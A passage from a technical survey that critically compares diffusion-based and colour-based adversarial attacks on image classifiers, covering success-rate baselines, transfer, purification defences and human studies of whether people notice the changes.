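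Diffusion attacks also need a second baseline, because some classifiers may fail on a photograph that has only been passed through the model. Jiang and colleagues tested this for their own method, APA. After its first stage, which only makes the model reproduce the photograph, the average error was 7.6%, compared with 6.8% for the originals. Reconstruction therefore explains almost none of APA's success, but other attacks reconstruct photographs differently and would need their own check.

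A success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Song and colleagues left failed searches out of their rate, while NatADiff allows up to five attempts at each picture. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. Real attempts at the same picture are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but a rate for five attempts still isn't directly comparable to a rate for one.

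Finally, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. Success rates for the two can differ hugely, as they did for the BigGAN attack by Dunn and colleagues. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and mistaking one terrier breed for another counts as much towards an untargeted rate as mistaking a terrier for a toaster. The rates in the rest of this section are untargeted.

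### Nine attacks on the same 1,000 photographs

Pan and colleagues compared their attack, IDATA, with eight others. The table shows the results for pictures made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. PI-FGSM is a pixel attack with a norm limit, and cAdv recolours parts of a photograph. The last column gives the average across the ten other classifiers after applying the correction above to each.

| Attack | White-box success, ResNet-50 | Average transfer success, ten other classifiers | Transfer after correction |
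|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 11.0% | 0% |
| PI-FGSM | 100% | 48.7% | 43.2% |
| cAdv | 97.6% | 40.9% | 34.1% |
| VENOM | 100% | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| ACA | 88.0% | 60.5% | 55.7% |
| DiffAttack | 96.8% | 60.9% | 56.0% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 100% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| IDATA | 97.7% | 62.7% | 58.1% |

The white-box success rates in the table are a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. ACA has the lowest white-box rate, yet its images fool other classifiers about as often as DiffAttack's. PI-FGSM and VENOM fool the surrogate every time but fool other classifiers less often than either. Nearly every attack succeeds when it can use the gradients of an undefended classifier.

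Average transfer rates depend heavily on which classifiers are included. On three older convolutional networks (VGG-19, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3), PI-FGSM succeeds 75.6% of the time on average, slightly more than DiffAttack's 73.9%. On Swin-B, a transformer, PI-FGSM succeeds 22.5% of the time and DiffAttack 56.2%. A paper that tested only the older networks would find no advantage for diffusion in this comparison. VENOM, by contrast, does worse on the older networks. Its average is 55.6%, but it fools those three between 36% and 43% of the time, and the four transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, between 62% and 69%.

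The choice of surrogate affects the transfer rate more than the choice among most of these diffusion attacks. When Pan and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with Inception v3, DiffAttack's average transfer rate fell from 60.9% to 39.3%, ACA's from 60.5% to 41.8% and IDATA's from 62.7% to 43.0%. With Swin-B as the surrogate, all three did slightly better than with ResNet-50. An attack with a reported rate of 40% may therefore be as strong as one with 60% if the two were tested with different surrogates.

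IDATA has the best average for all four surrogates that Pan and colleagues tried, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, or about 8 to 18 pictures in 1,000. The comparison also favors IDATA, because they chose its settings after testing several values but ran the rival attacks with official or default settings.

They also left out APA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Jiang and colleagues measured average success rates on nine other classifiers of 59.5% for ACA, 75.3% for the version of APA that uses ACA's gradient shortcut, and 88.0% for the version that computes the true gradient. ACA's average is nearly the same in both papers, which suggests that the results are roughly comparable. The stronger version of APA beats IDATA on all four classifiers, besides the surrogate, that both papers attack, for example by 93.5% to 71.3% on Inception v3. IDATA therefore has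 the highest success rate only among the attacks in its own table. APA isn't better in every respect, though, because its pictures are further from the originals by LPIPS.

### A robust victim gives much lower rates

Fazlija and colleagues instead attacked a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training. When they chose it, the model led a public ranking of ResNet-50 models for resistance to pixel changes of up to 4/255. They started from 2,966 photographs and let each attack use the target model's gradients.

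The table gives the success rate on this robust classifier, then the accuracy of four standard classifiers on the resulting pictures. Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolours the segments of a photograph using realistic colour distributions.

| Attack | Success on robust ResNet-50 | Accuracy: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
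| SemAdv | 14.2% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 74.5% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 79.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | 65.6% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 52.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 85.5% | 91.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

DiffAttack and ACA both have about half the white-box success rate here that they had in the comparison by Pan and colleagues. The photographs and the attack setups also differ, so adversarial training may not account for the whole drop.

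The photographs are unusually hard to attack. Fazlija and colleagues began with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and removed those that show no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394. For each class they then took the five photographs that the robust classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, and inspected them by hand with the aim of keeping three. Every attack therefore started from a confident, correct prediction, and none could count an image that the victim already misclassified as a success. If a classifier gives 99% to the correct class and 1% to the runner-up, the gap between the two log-probabilities is 4.6. At 60% and 40% the gap is 0.4, so an attack has far less to overcome.

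The attacks also ran with settings their creators had chosen for other classifiers. DiffAttack made 30 updates. ACA made ten and could change each value of its latent by at most 0.1. AdvPP drew one sample for each photograph. These settings make sense for comparing published attacks, but an attacker facing a robust classifier would presumably make the attack stronger or try more than once.

Other results suggest that this would help. AdvDiffuser, which does far more work on each picture, almost completely defeated three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. This shows that adversarial training against small pixel changes will not stop every diffusion attack, but the networks and photographs were different, so the result does not show what DiffAttack could achieve with more effort. Such training does not stop every colour attack either, since NCF had a 92.2% success rate on the same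 classifier and photographs where AdvPP had 8.1%. Running the same attacks, with the same settings and photographs, on an ordinary ResNet-50 would show how much of the fall in success rate is due to robust training.

Success rates can be even lower when the attacker has no access to the victim. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack that makes its pictures against several other classifiers and looks for the smallest change that fools a separate group of them. Only 108 of its 2,966 pictures (3.6%) fooled the robust ResNet-50. Looking for the smallest change probably contributed to the low rate, since a change just large enough to fool standard classifiers may be much too small to fool a robust one.

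### How the same pictures transfer

The right-hand columns of the table show attacks transferred the other way, from a robust classifier to standard ones. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 98.9% on the original pictures to 26.6% on ACA's. DiffAttack also transfers well, but AdvPP lowers accuracy much less.

These accuracies appear to cover only the pictures that had already fooled the robust classifier, not all 2,966 photographs. Calculating success over all the photographs changes the ranking. ACA fooled the robust classifier with 42.8% of the photographs, and the standard ResNet-50 mislabelled 73.4% of those, so about 31% of the original photographs produced an ACA picture that fooled both. The same calculation gives about 32% for NCF (92.2% times 34.4%) and about 21% for DiffAttack. A picture that has fooled the robust classifier is much more likely to fool the standard ResNet-50 too if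 it comes from ACA than if it comes from NCF, but the two attacks produce about as many pictures that fool both from the same number of photographs.

All three figures may understate transfer, because some pictures that failed to fool the robust classifier might have fooled the standard one. Even by this count, NCF does much worse than ACA on the other three classifiers.

Fazlija and colleagues also counted how many of the four standard classifiers each human-rated picture fooled. About 53% of ACA's pictures fooled all four and 17% fooled none. For DiffAttack the shares were 17% and 42%, and for AdvPP 2.5% and 76%. They take this pattern as evidence that the attacks had not simply exploited quirks of one robust ResNet-50. This is reasonable, but a picture that fools all five networks might also no longer show the object it was supposed to show.

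### Purification

A purifier such as DiffPure adds noise to each picture before classification, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack as well. This often works on fine pixel changes. Chen and colleagues argue that a diffusion attack is more likely to survive purification because its own denoising steps resemble a purifier, so any change left in the finished picture has already survived a similar process.

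Pan and colleagues tested this with Mixer-B as the surrogate and reported how much each attack's success rate fell when a purifier cleaned the pictures first. The table gives the remaining success rates, calculated by treating the reported drops as percentage points.

| Attack | Mixer-B, no defence | With DiffPure | With guided diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 100% | 58.5% | 44.5% |
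| cAdv | 100% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| VENOM | 82.2% | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| DiffAttack | 83.1% | 69.2% | 56.6% |
| ACA | 92.5% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9% | 86.5% | 78.8% |
| IDATA | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |

The diffusion attacks lose much less than the pixel attack, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument. IDATA loses the least because its changes are coarse and a purifier that removes fine noise has little to remove.

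But a purifier also damages ordinary photographs, and the raw success rate counts the resulting errors as successes for the attack. Jiang and colleagues made pictures with ViT-B as the surrogate and tested them on a defended Inception model, with and without DiffPure in front of it. ACA succeeded 59.8% of the time without DiffPure and 63.7% with it, but the error on untouched photographs also rose, from 6.8% to 15.4%. After correcting for that error, ACA's rate is 56.9% without DiffPure and 57.1% with it, so the purifier made the classifier less accurate but had almost no effect on the attack.

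In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, the attacker had the classifier's gradients, which is a generous assumption, but made the pictures without taking the purifier into account. Someone who knew about DiffPure could include it in the search for changes that survive purification. Success without this step is therefore good evidence that the purifier is inadequate, but failure would have been poor evidence that it was safe.

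### Older defended classifiers

Both papers also test their images on a group of Inception models trained with an early form of adversarial training. Most of these models learned from images altered to attack other, fixed networks. This training is weaker than the method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses PGD to create new attacks on the network as it learns.

With Mixer-B as the surrogate, the average success on four of these models was 62.8% for IDATA, 61.0% for ACA, 57.8% for VENOM, 47.5% for DiffAttack and 21.0% for PI-FGSM. Pan and colleagues conclude that IDATA remains highly potent against adversarially trained models, but their results also show that these particular models offer little protection. ACA fooled the ordinary Inception v3 58.6% of the time and one of the defended versions 63.8%. For IDATA the figures were 60.6% and 65.6%. The defence did reduce PI-FGSM's success from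 37.8% to 25.3%, so it gives some protection against the kind of attack it was meant for.

A newer defence is noticeably harder to fool. Jiang and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained vision transformer, again using ViT-B as the surrogate.

| Attack | Defended Inception v3 | Adversarially trained ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| NCF | 27.4% | 35.8% |
| ACA | 59.8% | 51.1% |
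| APA, gradient shortcut | 66.8% | 45.6% |
| APA, true gradient | 72.5% | 42.1% |

The success rate of the stronger version of APA falls 30 points when the victim changes from the older model to the newer one, even though the surrogate and the newer victim are both ViT-B models. ACA's falls only 9 points, and it moves from third place to first. The Inception models are not very robust by current standards, so a high success rate on them should not count as proof that an attack defeats adversarial training. This transformer and the robust ResNet-50 that Fazlija and colleagues used are harder tests. Even so, ACA's 51.1% on the transformer is high for an attack that had no access to it.

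The strength of the purifiers is harder to judge, because none of these attacks was designed to get around them. At most, the results show that DiffPure does not reliably remove changes made by a diffusion model.

### When the classifier is right

Every rate in this section is calculated by comparing the classifier's prediction with the original photograph's label. That label may no longer be correct after an attack changes the scene.

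An attack's success rate can include images that are not unrestricted adversarial examples under any of the definitions that Song et al., Brown et al. and Fazlija et al. proposed. Suppose an attack redraws a green lizard with a frill round its neck. ImageNet has a separate class for frilled lizards, so if the classifier labels the image "frilled lizard", it is right, but the attack still counts as a success. If the attack instead produces a greenish smear that nobody could name, the classifier must still assign it a class, and the result will almost certainly count as a success too.

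If people still see the original class in a share k of the pictures counted as successes, the real success rate is k times the reported one. ACA's transfer rate of 60.5% would fall to 54.5% if k were 0.9 and to 42.4% if k were 0.7. DiffAttack's reported rate is 0.4 points higher than ACA's, so a small difference in k between the two attacks could change which has the higher real rate.

This matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its pictures as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with an abstract main object and a much less detailed background. An abstract picture of a teapot can still belong to the class "teapot", but their raters never named the object, so the ratings don't show how often ACA's pictures keep their original class. Pan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues didn't use human labels for their ACA success rates either.

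ACA's strong transfer is therefore ambiguous. Standard classifiers of quite different designs mislabelled between 64% and 73% of the ACA pictures that had fooled the robust ResNet-50. It may be that ACA exploits weaknesses that all these networks share, or that many of its pictures no longer show the right object clearly, in which case any competent classifier would fail on them. Its first place on the adversarially trained transformer is ambiguous for the same reason.

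Having another network check the labels would not help, because transfer attacks are designed to fool networks the attacker has never seen. If the checking network disagreed with the original label, nobody could tell whether the attack had changed the object or had just fooled that network too.

Finer classes make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues also tested IDATA on CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report 84.0% transfer success, although the classifiers already mislabelled 22.4% of the untouched photographs on average. The usual correction lowers the rate to about 80%. But some of these birds differ only in small details of plumage, which a diffusion model may repaint. As with NatADiff's dog breeds, most people could not check the label.

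For ordinary ImageNet classes, a useful check would take little work. People could judge whether each picture in a random sample of an attack's successes still shows the original class. The sample should be mixed with untouched photographs, because people sometimes reject those too. If k, the share of successes that still show the original class, were about 0.8, a sample of 200 successes would estimate it to within about 6 percentage points, before allowing for disagreement among the judges.

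## Whether people notice the changes

An attack's success rate doesn't measure whether people can see the changes. Papers on unrestricted attacks usually claim that the changes are hard to notice, but in a literature review for SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers never check image quality and many others rely only on automatic scores. A few include studies with people, but these are mostly small and part of a paper that proposes an attack.

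### Human studies in the attack papers

In the main text of their AdvDiff paper, Dai and colleagues argue from FID, LPIPS and similar scores that people would not notice their attack. They add a user study in a supplement, but it covers only MNIST and only flipped labels, meaning pictures that really show the wrong digit. They count 425 of these among 1,000 pictures from their version of Song's GAN attack and 102 among 1,000 from AdvDiff. This is evidence that AdvDiff preserves the label more often, but not that people miss the changes, because a digit can remain a clear 3 and still look odd. The count for the GAN attack also seems high. Crowd workers in Song and colleagues' study saw the intended digit in at least 85% of pictures, so the version that AdvDiff beat was probably weaker than the original.

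*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023), which introduced AdvPP, reports one human test on digits and another on photographs. In the digit test, five annotators named the digit in 1,800 attacked pictures per method. They gave the original digit for 92.6% of AdvPP's pictures and for 88.4% to 90.1% of those from three other attacks. Similar scores were expected because the team had tuned every attack so that about 90% of its pictures would keep their digit. This let them compare success rates at roughly equal legibility.

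The test on photographs comes closer to measuring whether people can see the changes. The team attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, none of which showed people. Annotators saw each photograph beside its attacked version and had to pick the one a computer had modified. Someone who could see no difference would pick the wrong one half the time.

| Attack | Annotators chose the wrong picture | Success on ResNet-50 |
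|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6% | 94.2% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 90.4% |
| ACE | 11.2% | 91.2% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 93.3% |
| AdvPP, c = 20 | 25.4% | 91.3% |
| AdvPP, c = 10 | 28.3% | 88.4% |
| AdvPP, c = 5 | 31.2% | 84.5% |

NCF, ColorFool, ACE and cAdv all change an image's colours. In AdvPP, the number c sets how strongly the attack pushes towards a wrong label. Raising c fools the classifier more often but fools people less often.

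If annotators either see the change or guess at random, an error rate of w means they see the change in a share 1 − 2w of cases. That gives 95% for NCF, 49% for AdvPP's strongest setting and 38% for its gentlest. The results support the claim that AdvPP is harder to spot than the colour attacks, but not the claim that people can't tell its pictures from real ones. Random guessing on 1,000 pairs would nearly always give an error rate between 47% and 53%, far above the 31.2% for AdvPP's gentlest setting.

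This test makes changes easier to find than they would usually be outside the laboratory, because annotators see the original alongside, which helps a lot and which other viewers seldom have. The main text also doesn't say how many annotators judged the photographs, so a reader can't tell whether the result depends on a few unusually observant people.

Bhattad and colleagues, who proposed cAdv in 2020, also used human raters. In their review, Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no earlier study, including the cAdv one, adequately measured whether people notice unrestricted attacks. The studies typically leave out at least one detail that readers need, such as who took part, how the researchers chose the sample size, or whether anyone checked that participants were paying attention.

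### How SCOOTER works

SCOOTER is both a protocol for such studies and a set of results. Its main results come from 346 people in six studies, one per attack. The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They used a desktop or laptop computer, and most of those who finished earned £2.70, based on 18 minutes at £9 an hour.

Prolific had already filtered out people who reported colour blindness or a lack of fluency in English. Participants then had to pass a colour-vision check, because someone who can't distinguish certain colours could easily miss a recoloured picture. The check had five images made of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one with none, and a single mistake ended the study for that person. A surprising number failed even though they had told Prolific they were not colour-blind. Many of them had never chosen "I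 don't see a digit", which suggests that some were careless rather than colour-blind.

Participants then received a short explanation of what counts as a modified picture and took a comprehension check with six pairs. Each pair contained an untouched photograph and a modified one, and participants had to identify the modified picture in at least five pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 11% of the time. The team made these modifications by hand with an online photo editor, because using one of the attacks would have trained participants to spot that attack.

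The main part had 106 pictures, shown one at a time in random order. Fifty were untouched photographs, 50 were images from successful runs of the attack under study, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were photographs so badly corrupted that anyone looking at them would call them modified. The other three had a written instruction to choose a particular rating. The results exclude anyone who failed two of the six.

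Of the 128 people invited to the SemAdv study, 74 remained. The colour-vision check removed 17, the comprehension check 16 and the attention checks 5, and another 16 dropped out or had technical trouble. The NCF and cAdv studies had 61 participants each, and the three studies of diffusion attacks had 50 each.

Participants rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). The team sampled the untouched and attacked pictures independently, so participants usually did not see both versions of the same photograph. This is closer to ordinary viewing than Zhang's paired test.

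All the untouched pictures came from the 2,966 photographs that the attacks started from. The team screened these by hand and tried to remove anything that might look edited for reasons unrelated to an attack. They replaced or cropped pictures with watermarks, coloured frames, filters or visible noise. They also removed collages and computer-rendered scenes, and dropped the whole class of website screenshots.

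The original plan, described in *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), was to use a slider from −100 to +100 and 690 annotators for each of three attacks, enough to collect about ten ratings per picture. The final studies used roughly a tenth as many people, which is still plenty for measuring an attack's average rating but too few for judging individual pictures. The 1,839 NCF pictures that people rated received fewer than two ratings each on average.

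### Three attacks on colour

Three of the six attacks change only colours and use neither a GAN nor a diffusion model, which makes them a useful comparison.

SemAdv, the simplest, shifts a picture's hue and saturation while leaving its brightness alone. Fazlija and colleagues allowed it 1,000 trials per photograph.

cAdv uses a network that normally adds colour to pictures from a few hints about which colour belongs where. The attacker changes the hints until the recoloured picture fools the classifier.

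NCF recolours each segment of a photograph, such as sky or wall, with colours that the same kind of segment has in a large collection of labelled scenes. In principle, this keeps the colours plausible.

The diffusion attacks were DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA. Fazlija and colleagues started with a hypothesis they call naive, that more sophisticated attacks would produce more convincing pictures.

A seventh study, added later with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, the transfer attack that looks for the smallest change that works. The raters saw only pictures from the 108 (3.6%) that had fooled the robust ResNet-50.

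### The ratings

The table gives the average ratings from all seven studies. The gap is the average for untouched photographs minus the average for attacked ones, calculated before rounding.

| Attack | Raters | Attacked pictures | Untouched photographs | Gap | Gap divided by the tolerance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 9.9 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 13.0 |
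| NCF | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 13.6 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 11.9 |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 9.4 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 50 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

No attack comes close to passing, since even the smallest gap is five times the tolerance. On average, raters placed NCF pictures closer to "definitely modified" than to "probably modified", and AdvPP pictures about halfway between "probably modified" and "unsure".

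More sophisticated attacks are not consistently harder to notice. SemAdv, which only shifts hue and saturation, has a smaller gap than DiffAttack and nearly the same gap as ACA. NCF is the most conspicuous attack, even though it uses realistic colours. As a group, the diffusion attacks are less noticeable than the colour attacks, but much of that difference is due to AdvPP.

Zhang's paired test put NCF, cAdv and AdvPP in the same order, with NCF the easiest to spot and AdvPP the hardest. The two teams used different raters, questions and victim models, so their agreement makes the order more credible.

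The ratings for untouched photographs also vary, although all seven studies drew on the same photographs. The average rating is between 0.92 and 1.03 in four studies, but only 0.72, 0.59 and 0.49 in the studies of ACA, AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that raters become suspicious of every picture when the changes are less obvious. This fits the time people spent on each picture, which averaged about 8.3 seconds in the AdvPP and ACA studies and between 5.9 and 6.6 seconds in the SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack studies.

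For this reason, the gap is a better measure than the rating of attacked pictures alone. SemAdv's pictures have a slightly higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA's raters also gave the real photographs lower ratings, so ACA has the smaller gap. Fazlija and colleagues treat the two as about equally successful. Each study had its own group of raters, so small differences between attacks shouldn't carry much weight.

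### Testing whether two averages are close enough

Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference. They calculate how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two averages were actually equal. If this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, researchers usually conclude that the difference is real.

A significance test for a difference in averages is the wrong test for an attack that aims to go unnoticed. A large p-value could mean that the averages are equal, or only that the study was too small to detect a difference. The fewer people a study asks, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

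An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than the tolerance, and the attack has to overturn that assumption. Let D be the true gap between real and attacked pictures. SCOOTER uses two one-sided tests, one for each way in which D could be too large:

- The lower test assumes D < −0.2, meaning that people rate attacked pictures as clearly more real than real photographs.
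- The upper test assumes D > 0.2, meaning that people rate attacked pictures as clearly more modified.

An attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. Each test compares the observed gap D̂ with one edge of the tolerance and divides by the standard error, which measures how much the observed gap would vary from one such study to the next:

t_lower = (D̂ + 0.2) / SE, t_upper = (D̂ − 0.2) / SE.

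A large positive t_lower gives a small p-value for the lower test, and a large negative t_upper gives a small p-value for the upper test. Fazlija and colleagues estimated D̂ and SE with a statistical model that accounts for each participant rating a different random selection of pictures.

Three invented studies show how the results can come out, using a normal approximation.

| Observed gap | Standard error | Lower p-value | Upper p-value | Conclusion |
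|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0000003 | 0.001 | Close enough to count as equivalent |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Undecided, because the study is too imprecise |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.000000001 | 0.99997 | Different by more than the tolerance |

The last line resembles SCOOTER's results. The lower p-value is at most 0.0000002 in all seven studies, but this only rules out the odd possibility that attacked pictures look clearly more real than real ones. A reader skimming for small p-values could easily mistake it for a success.

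The upper p-value is 1.000 to three decimal places for the six main attacks and 0.99985 for GA-DMI-FSA. Fazlija and colleagues write that these tests failed to reach significance, and that this indicates a gap beyond the tolerance. Failing to reach significance doesn't indicate that by itself, because the undecided study in the table also fails, with a p-value of 0.31, and its gap could be within the tolerance or beyond it.

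SCOOTER's p-values are so close to 1 that they show people saw a difference larger than the tolerance of 0.2, which is a much stronger result than failing to prove that they saw none. The p-value of the upper test is the probability that a study would find a gap as small as the observed one, or smaller, if the true gap were exactly 0.2. For GA-DMI-FSA this is 99.985%, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up only 0.015% of the time. This gives a p-value of 0.00015 for the reverse test, which assumes that the gap is 0.2 or less, and is strong evidence against that assumption. The evidence is stronger still for the other six attacks.

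The seventh study may have had too few raters for any attack to pass. Its two p-values and its gap imply a standard error of about 0.2. An attack passes only if the size of its gap plus roughly 1.7 standard errors is less than 0.2, so with a standard error of 0.2, even an attack with a gap of zero would fail. Ratings of a truly unnoticeable attack might vary less from person to person, which would reduce the standard error. Still, researchers who expect their attack to pass should probably plan for more than 50 raters.

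### Where the tolerance comes from

Fazlija and colleagues based the tolerance of 0.2 on redrawing groups of 50 raters 50 million times for each of the first three studies. The average rating of untouched photographs varied most in the SemAdv study, from 0.75 to 1.11, which is just within 0.2 of the overall value of 0.92.

The method makes ratings look more stable than they are. Any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people share at least 39 members, so their averages are bound to be similar. After correcting for this overlap, the standard deviation between entirely new groups of 50 would be about 0.06, compared with 0.026 to 0.036 in the simulations. In the later studies, average ratings for untouched photographs were as low as 0.49, well outside even the corrected variation. The tolerance allows for a change of raters but not for an attack's effect on how people rate the other images.

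Every attack would still fail if the tolerance were 0.54, the difference between the lowest and highest averages for untouched photographs across the seven studies (0.49 and 1.03). The smallest gap is nearly twice that. Each attack is also compared with photographs rated by the same people in the same session, so a general rise in suspicion affects both averages.

The larger problem is the 0.2 limit itself. Nobody has shown that an attack with a gap of 0.15 would get past a moderator or that one with a gap of 0.25 would be caught. An attack could also visibly ruin one picture in 20 and still be right at the limit. If raters scored the other 19 exactly like real photographs and that one dropped from +2 to −2, the average would fall by 0.2. This hardly matters for the seven attacks here, because none is close to the limit, but it will matter if a later attack gets close.

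The test also measures how an attack's pictures look on average, but an attacker may need only one convincing picture. AdvPP's average is −0.52 and individual ratings vary widely, so some of its pictures may well look untouched. An attacker could generate many and keep the best, if they could identify them. SCOOTER has too few ratings per picture to estimate reliably how many look untouched.

### Participants knew what to look for

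Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study with the question, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Their instructions listed filters, odd colours, added or removed objects and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. Participants also knew that correct ratings would improve their place on a leaderboard. The researchers describe the instructions as free of priming, which is fair in that they don't mention any particular attack. But participants were certainly looking for edits, unlike someone scrolling through holiday photographs.

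SCOOTER therefore measures whether people can notice a change when they look for one, not how often they would notice without being asked, which is surely less often. The stricter test is a reasonable way to define "looks unmodified", because a security reviewer would be paying attention, and an attack that only works on people who aren't has a weaker claim to being unnoticeable.

Suspicion alone can't explain the gap, because participants were equally suspicious of the real photographs and still rated them as real on average. They also judged quickly, averaging about six seconds per picture in most of the studies, and those who finished faster tended to do slightly better.

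Even so, a gap in the ratings doesn't mean that people would catch an attack in practice. In each study, half of the ordinary pictures came from an attack. If only one picture in 1,000 did, a moderator who flags 90% of attacked pictures and 10% of real ones would flag about 100 real pictures in every 1,000 and, most likely, the attacked one. Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. The moderator can usually see the difference, but the attacker might still get through because nobody has time to follow up every flag.

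### A robust classifier may call for larger changes

All the attacked pictures in the ratings had fooled a classifier trained to resist small changes. A classifier without that training might have been fooled by smaller changes that people would miss. NCF and cAdv produced stronger colours in the study by Fazlija and colleagues than in the papers that proposed them. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the examples in those papers may have been chosen because they looked good, or that the robust classifier may have made larger changes necessary.

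The paired test in the AdvPP paper is the best available evidence on this point, because Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. Their annotators still identified the modified picture 97% of the time for NCF, 83% for cAdv and between 69% and 75% for AdvPP. The robust classifier therefore isn't the whole explanation for these three attacks, though it could account for part of the gap. There is no similar comparison for SemAdv, DiffAttack or ACA.

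Raters also noticed the changes made by GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for small changes and makes its pictures without using the robust classifier. But they saw only the 108 pictures that fooled that classifier. These probably had larger changes than the other 2,858, so the result may not apply to the rest.

In reply, Fazlija and colleagues also compared each picture's human rating with the number of standard classifiers it fooled. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on which classifier is attacked. The comparison can't settle that question, because every picture in it had already fooled the robust classifier, which excludes less altered pictures that might have fooled only a weaker one.

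Running the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and having people rate the results would answer the question directly. The team estimates that raters would cost about $293 per attack and that generating a full set of ACA pictures would take about 124 hours on a graphics card.

### What the attack did and what the model did

When raters mark an image from a diffusion attack as modified, they may be reacting to the attack or to the small changes the diffusion model makes even without one. SCOOTER includes no photographs that were passed through a diffusion model without an attack, so it can't separate the two effects.

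Picture size may have given raters another clue. In the SCOOTER study, DiffAttack worked at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256, but most of the untouched photographs kept their original dimensions. The paper doesn't mention matching the sizes for display. If the team didn't match them, raters might have learned that small, square or blurry pictures tended to be the modified ones. This would widen the gap for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's changes.

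If the model or the resizing leaves visible marks, the attacker's picture still doesn't pass as an ordinary photograph, even though the attack didn't cause them. The attacker might be able to remove some of these marks with a better decoder or a higher resolution, without changing the attack. A fairer baseline would be photographs that had not been attacked but had gone through the same resizing, encoding and decoding.

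### Who took part, and changes along the way

The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29, and people from South Africa were over-represented. Ratings varied somewhat with age and time of day, but Fazlija and colleagues report that no group's averages contradicted the overall result. Younger people who spend a lot of time with edited pictures may be unusually good at spotting edits, though the studies weren't designed to test this.

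During the first three studies, the team also raised the pay, enlarged the rating buttons and removed comprehension questions that too many people had got wrong. In the cAdv study, they let seven people continue after getting only four of six pairs right, but left their ratings out of the main results. Including those ratings would narrow the gap from 2.59 to 2.54. Stricter rules for excluding inattentive people moved the average for attacked pictures by about 0.015 and the average for real ones by about 0.04. Changes this small don't matter when the gaps are 1 or more.

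### Attacks that nobody rated in SCOOTER

All the attacks in SCOOTER first appeared in 2024 or earlier, so the studies don't cover VENOM, APA, DiffAdvMAP, NatADiff, the Latent Transfer Attack or IDATA. They also leave out pictures generated from scratch.

Each attack also ran with only one group of settings, mostly the defaults from its own paper or code. Zhang's test showed that a gentler AdvPP is harder to spot, and the same could be true of other attacks. But gentler attacks would have fooled the robust classifier even less often, and AdvPP fooled it with only 8.1% of photographs at the settings tested.

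AdvDiffuser is the most interesting omission among the older attacks. In its creators' tests, it almost always fooled adversarially trained classifiers, with a much lower LPIPS than other teams measured for DiffAttack. If people noticed it as easily as DiffAttack, the case against these attacks would be much stronger; otherwise, AdvDiffuser would be the first real exception. A SCOOTER study costs about £215 in participant payments, so the teams behind AdvDiffuser and the newer attacks could test fairly cheaply whether people notice their changes.

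## Automatic measures of image quality compared with human ratings

Many attack papers use automatic scores instead of human raters. These scores measure how far an altered image, or a set of them, is from a reference. Only a comparison with human ratings can show whether that distance predicts how edited an image looks.

### What each score compares

SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ all compare one altered picture with its original. SSIM is the simplest. It slides a small window over both pictures and computes, at each position,

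(2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)).

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, κ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all positions.

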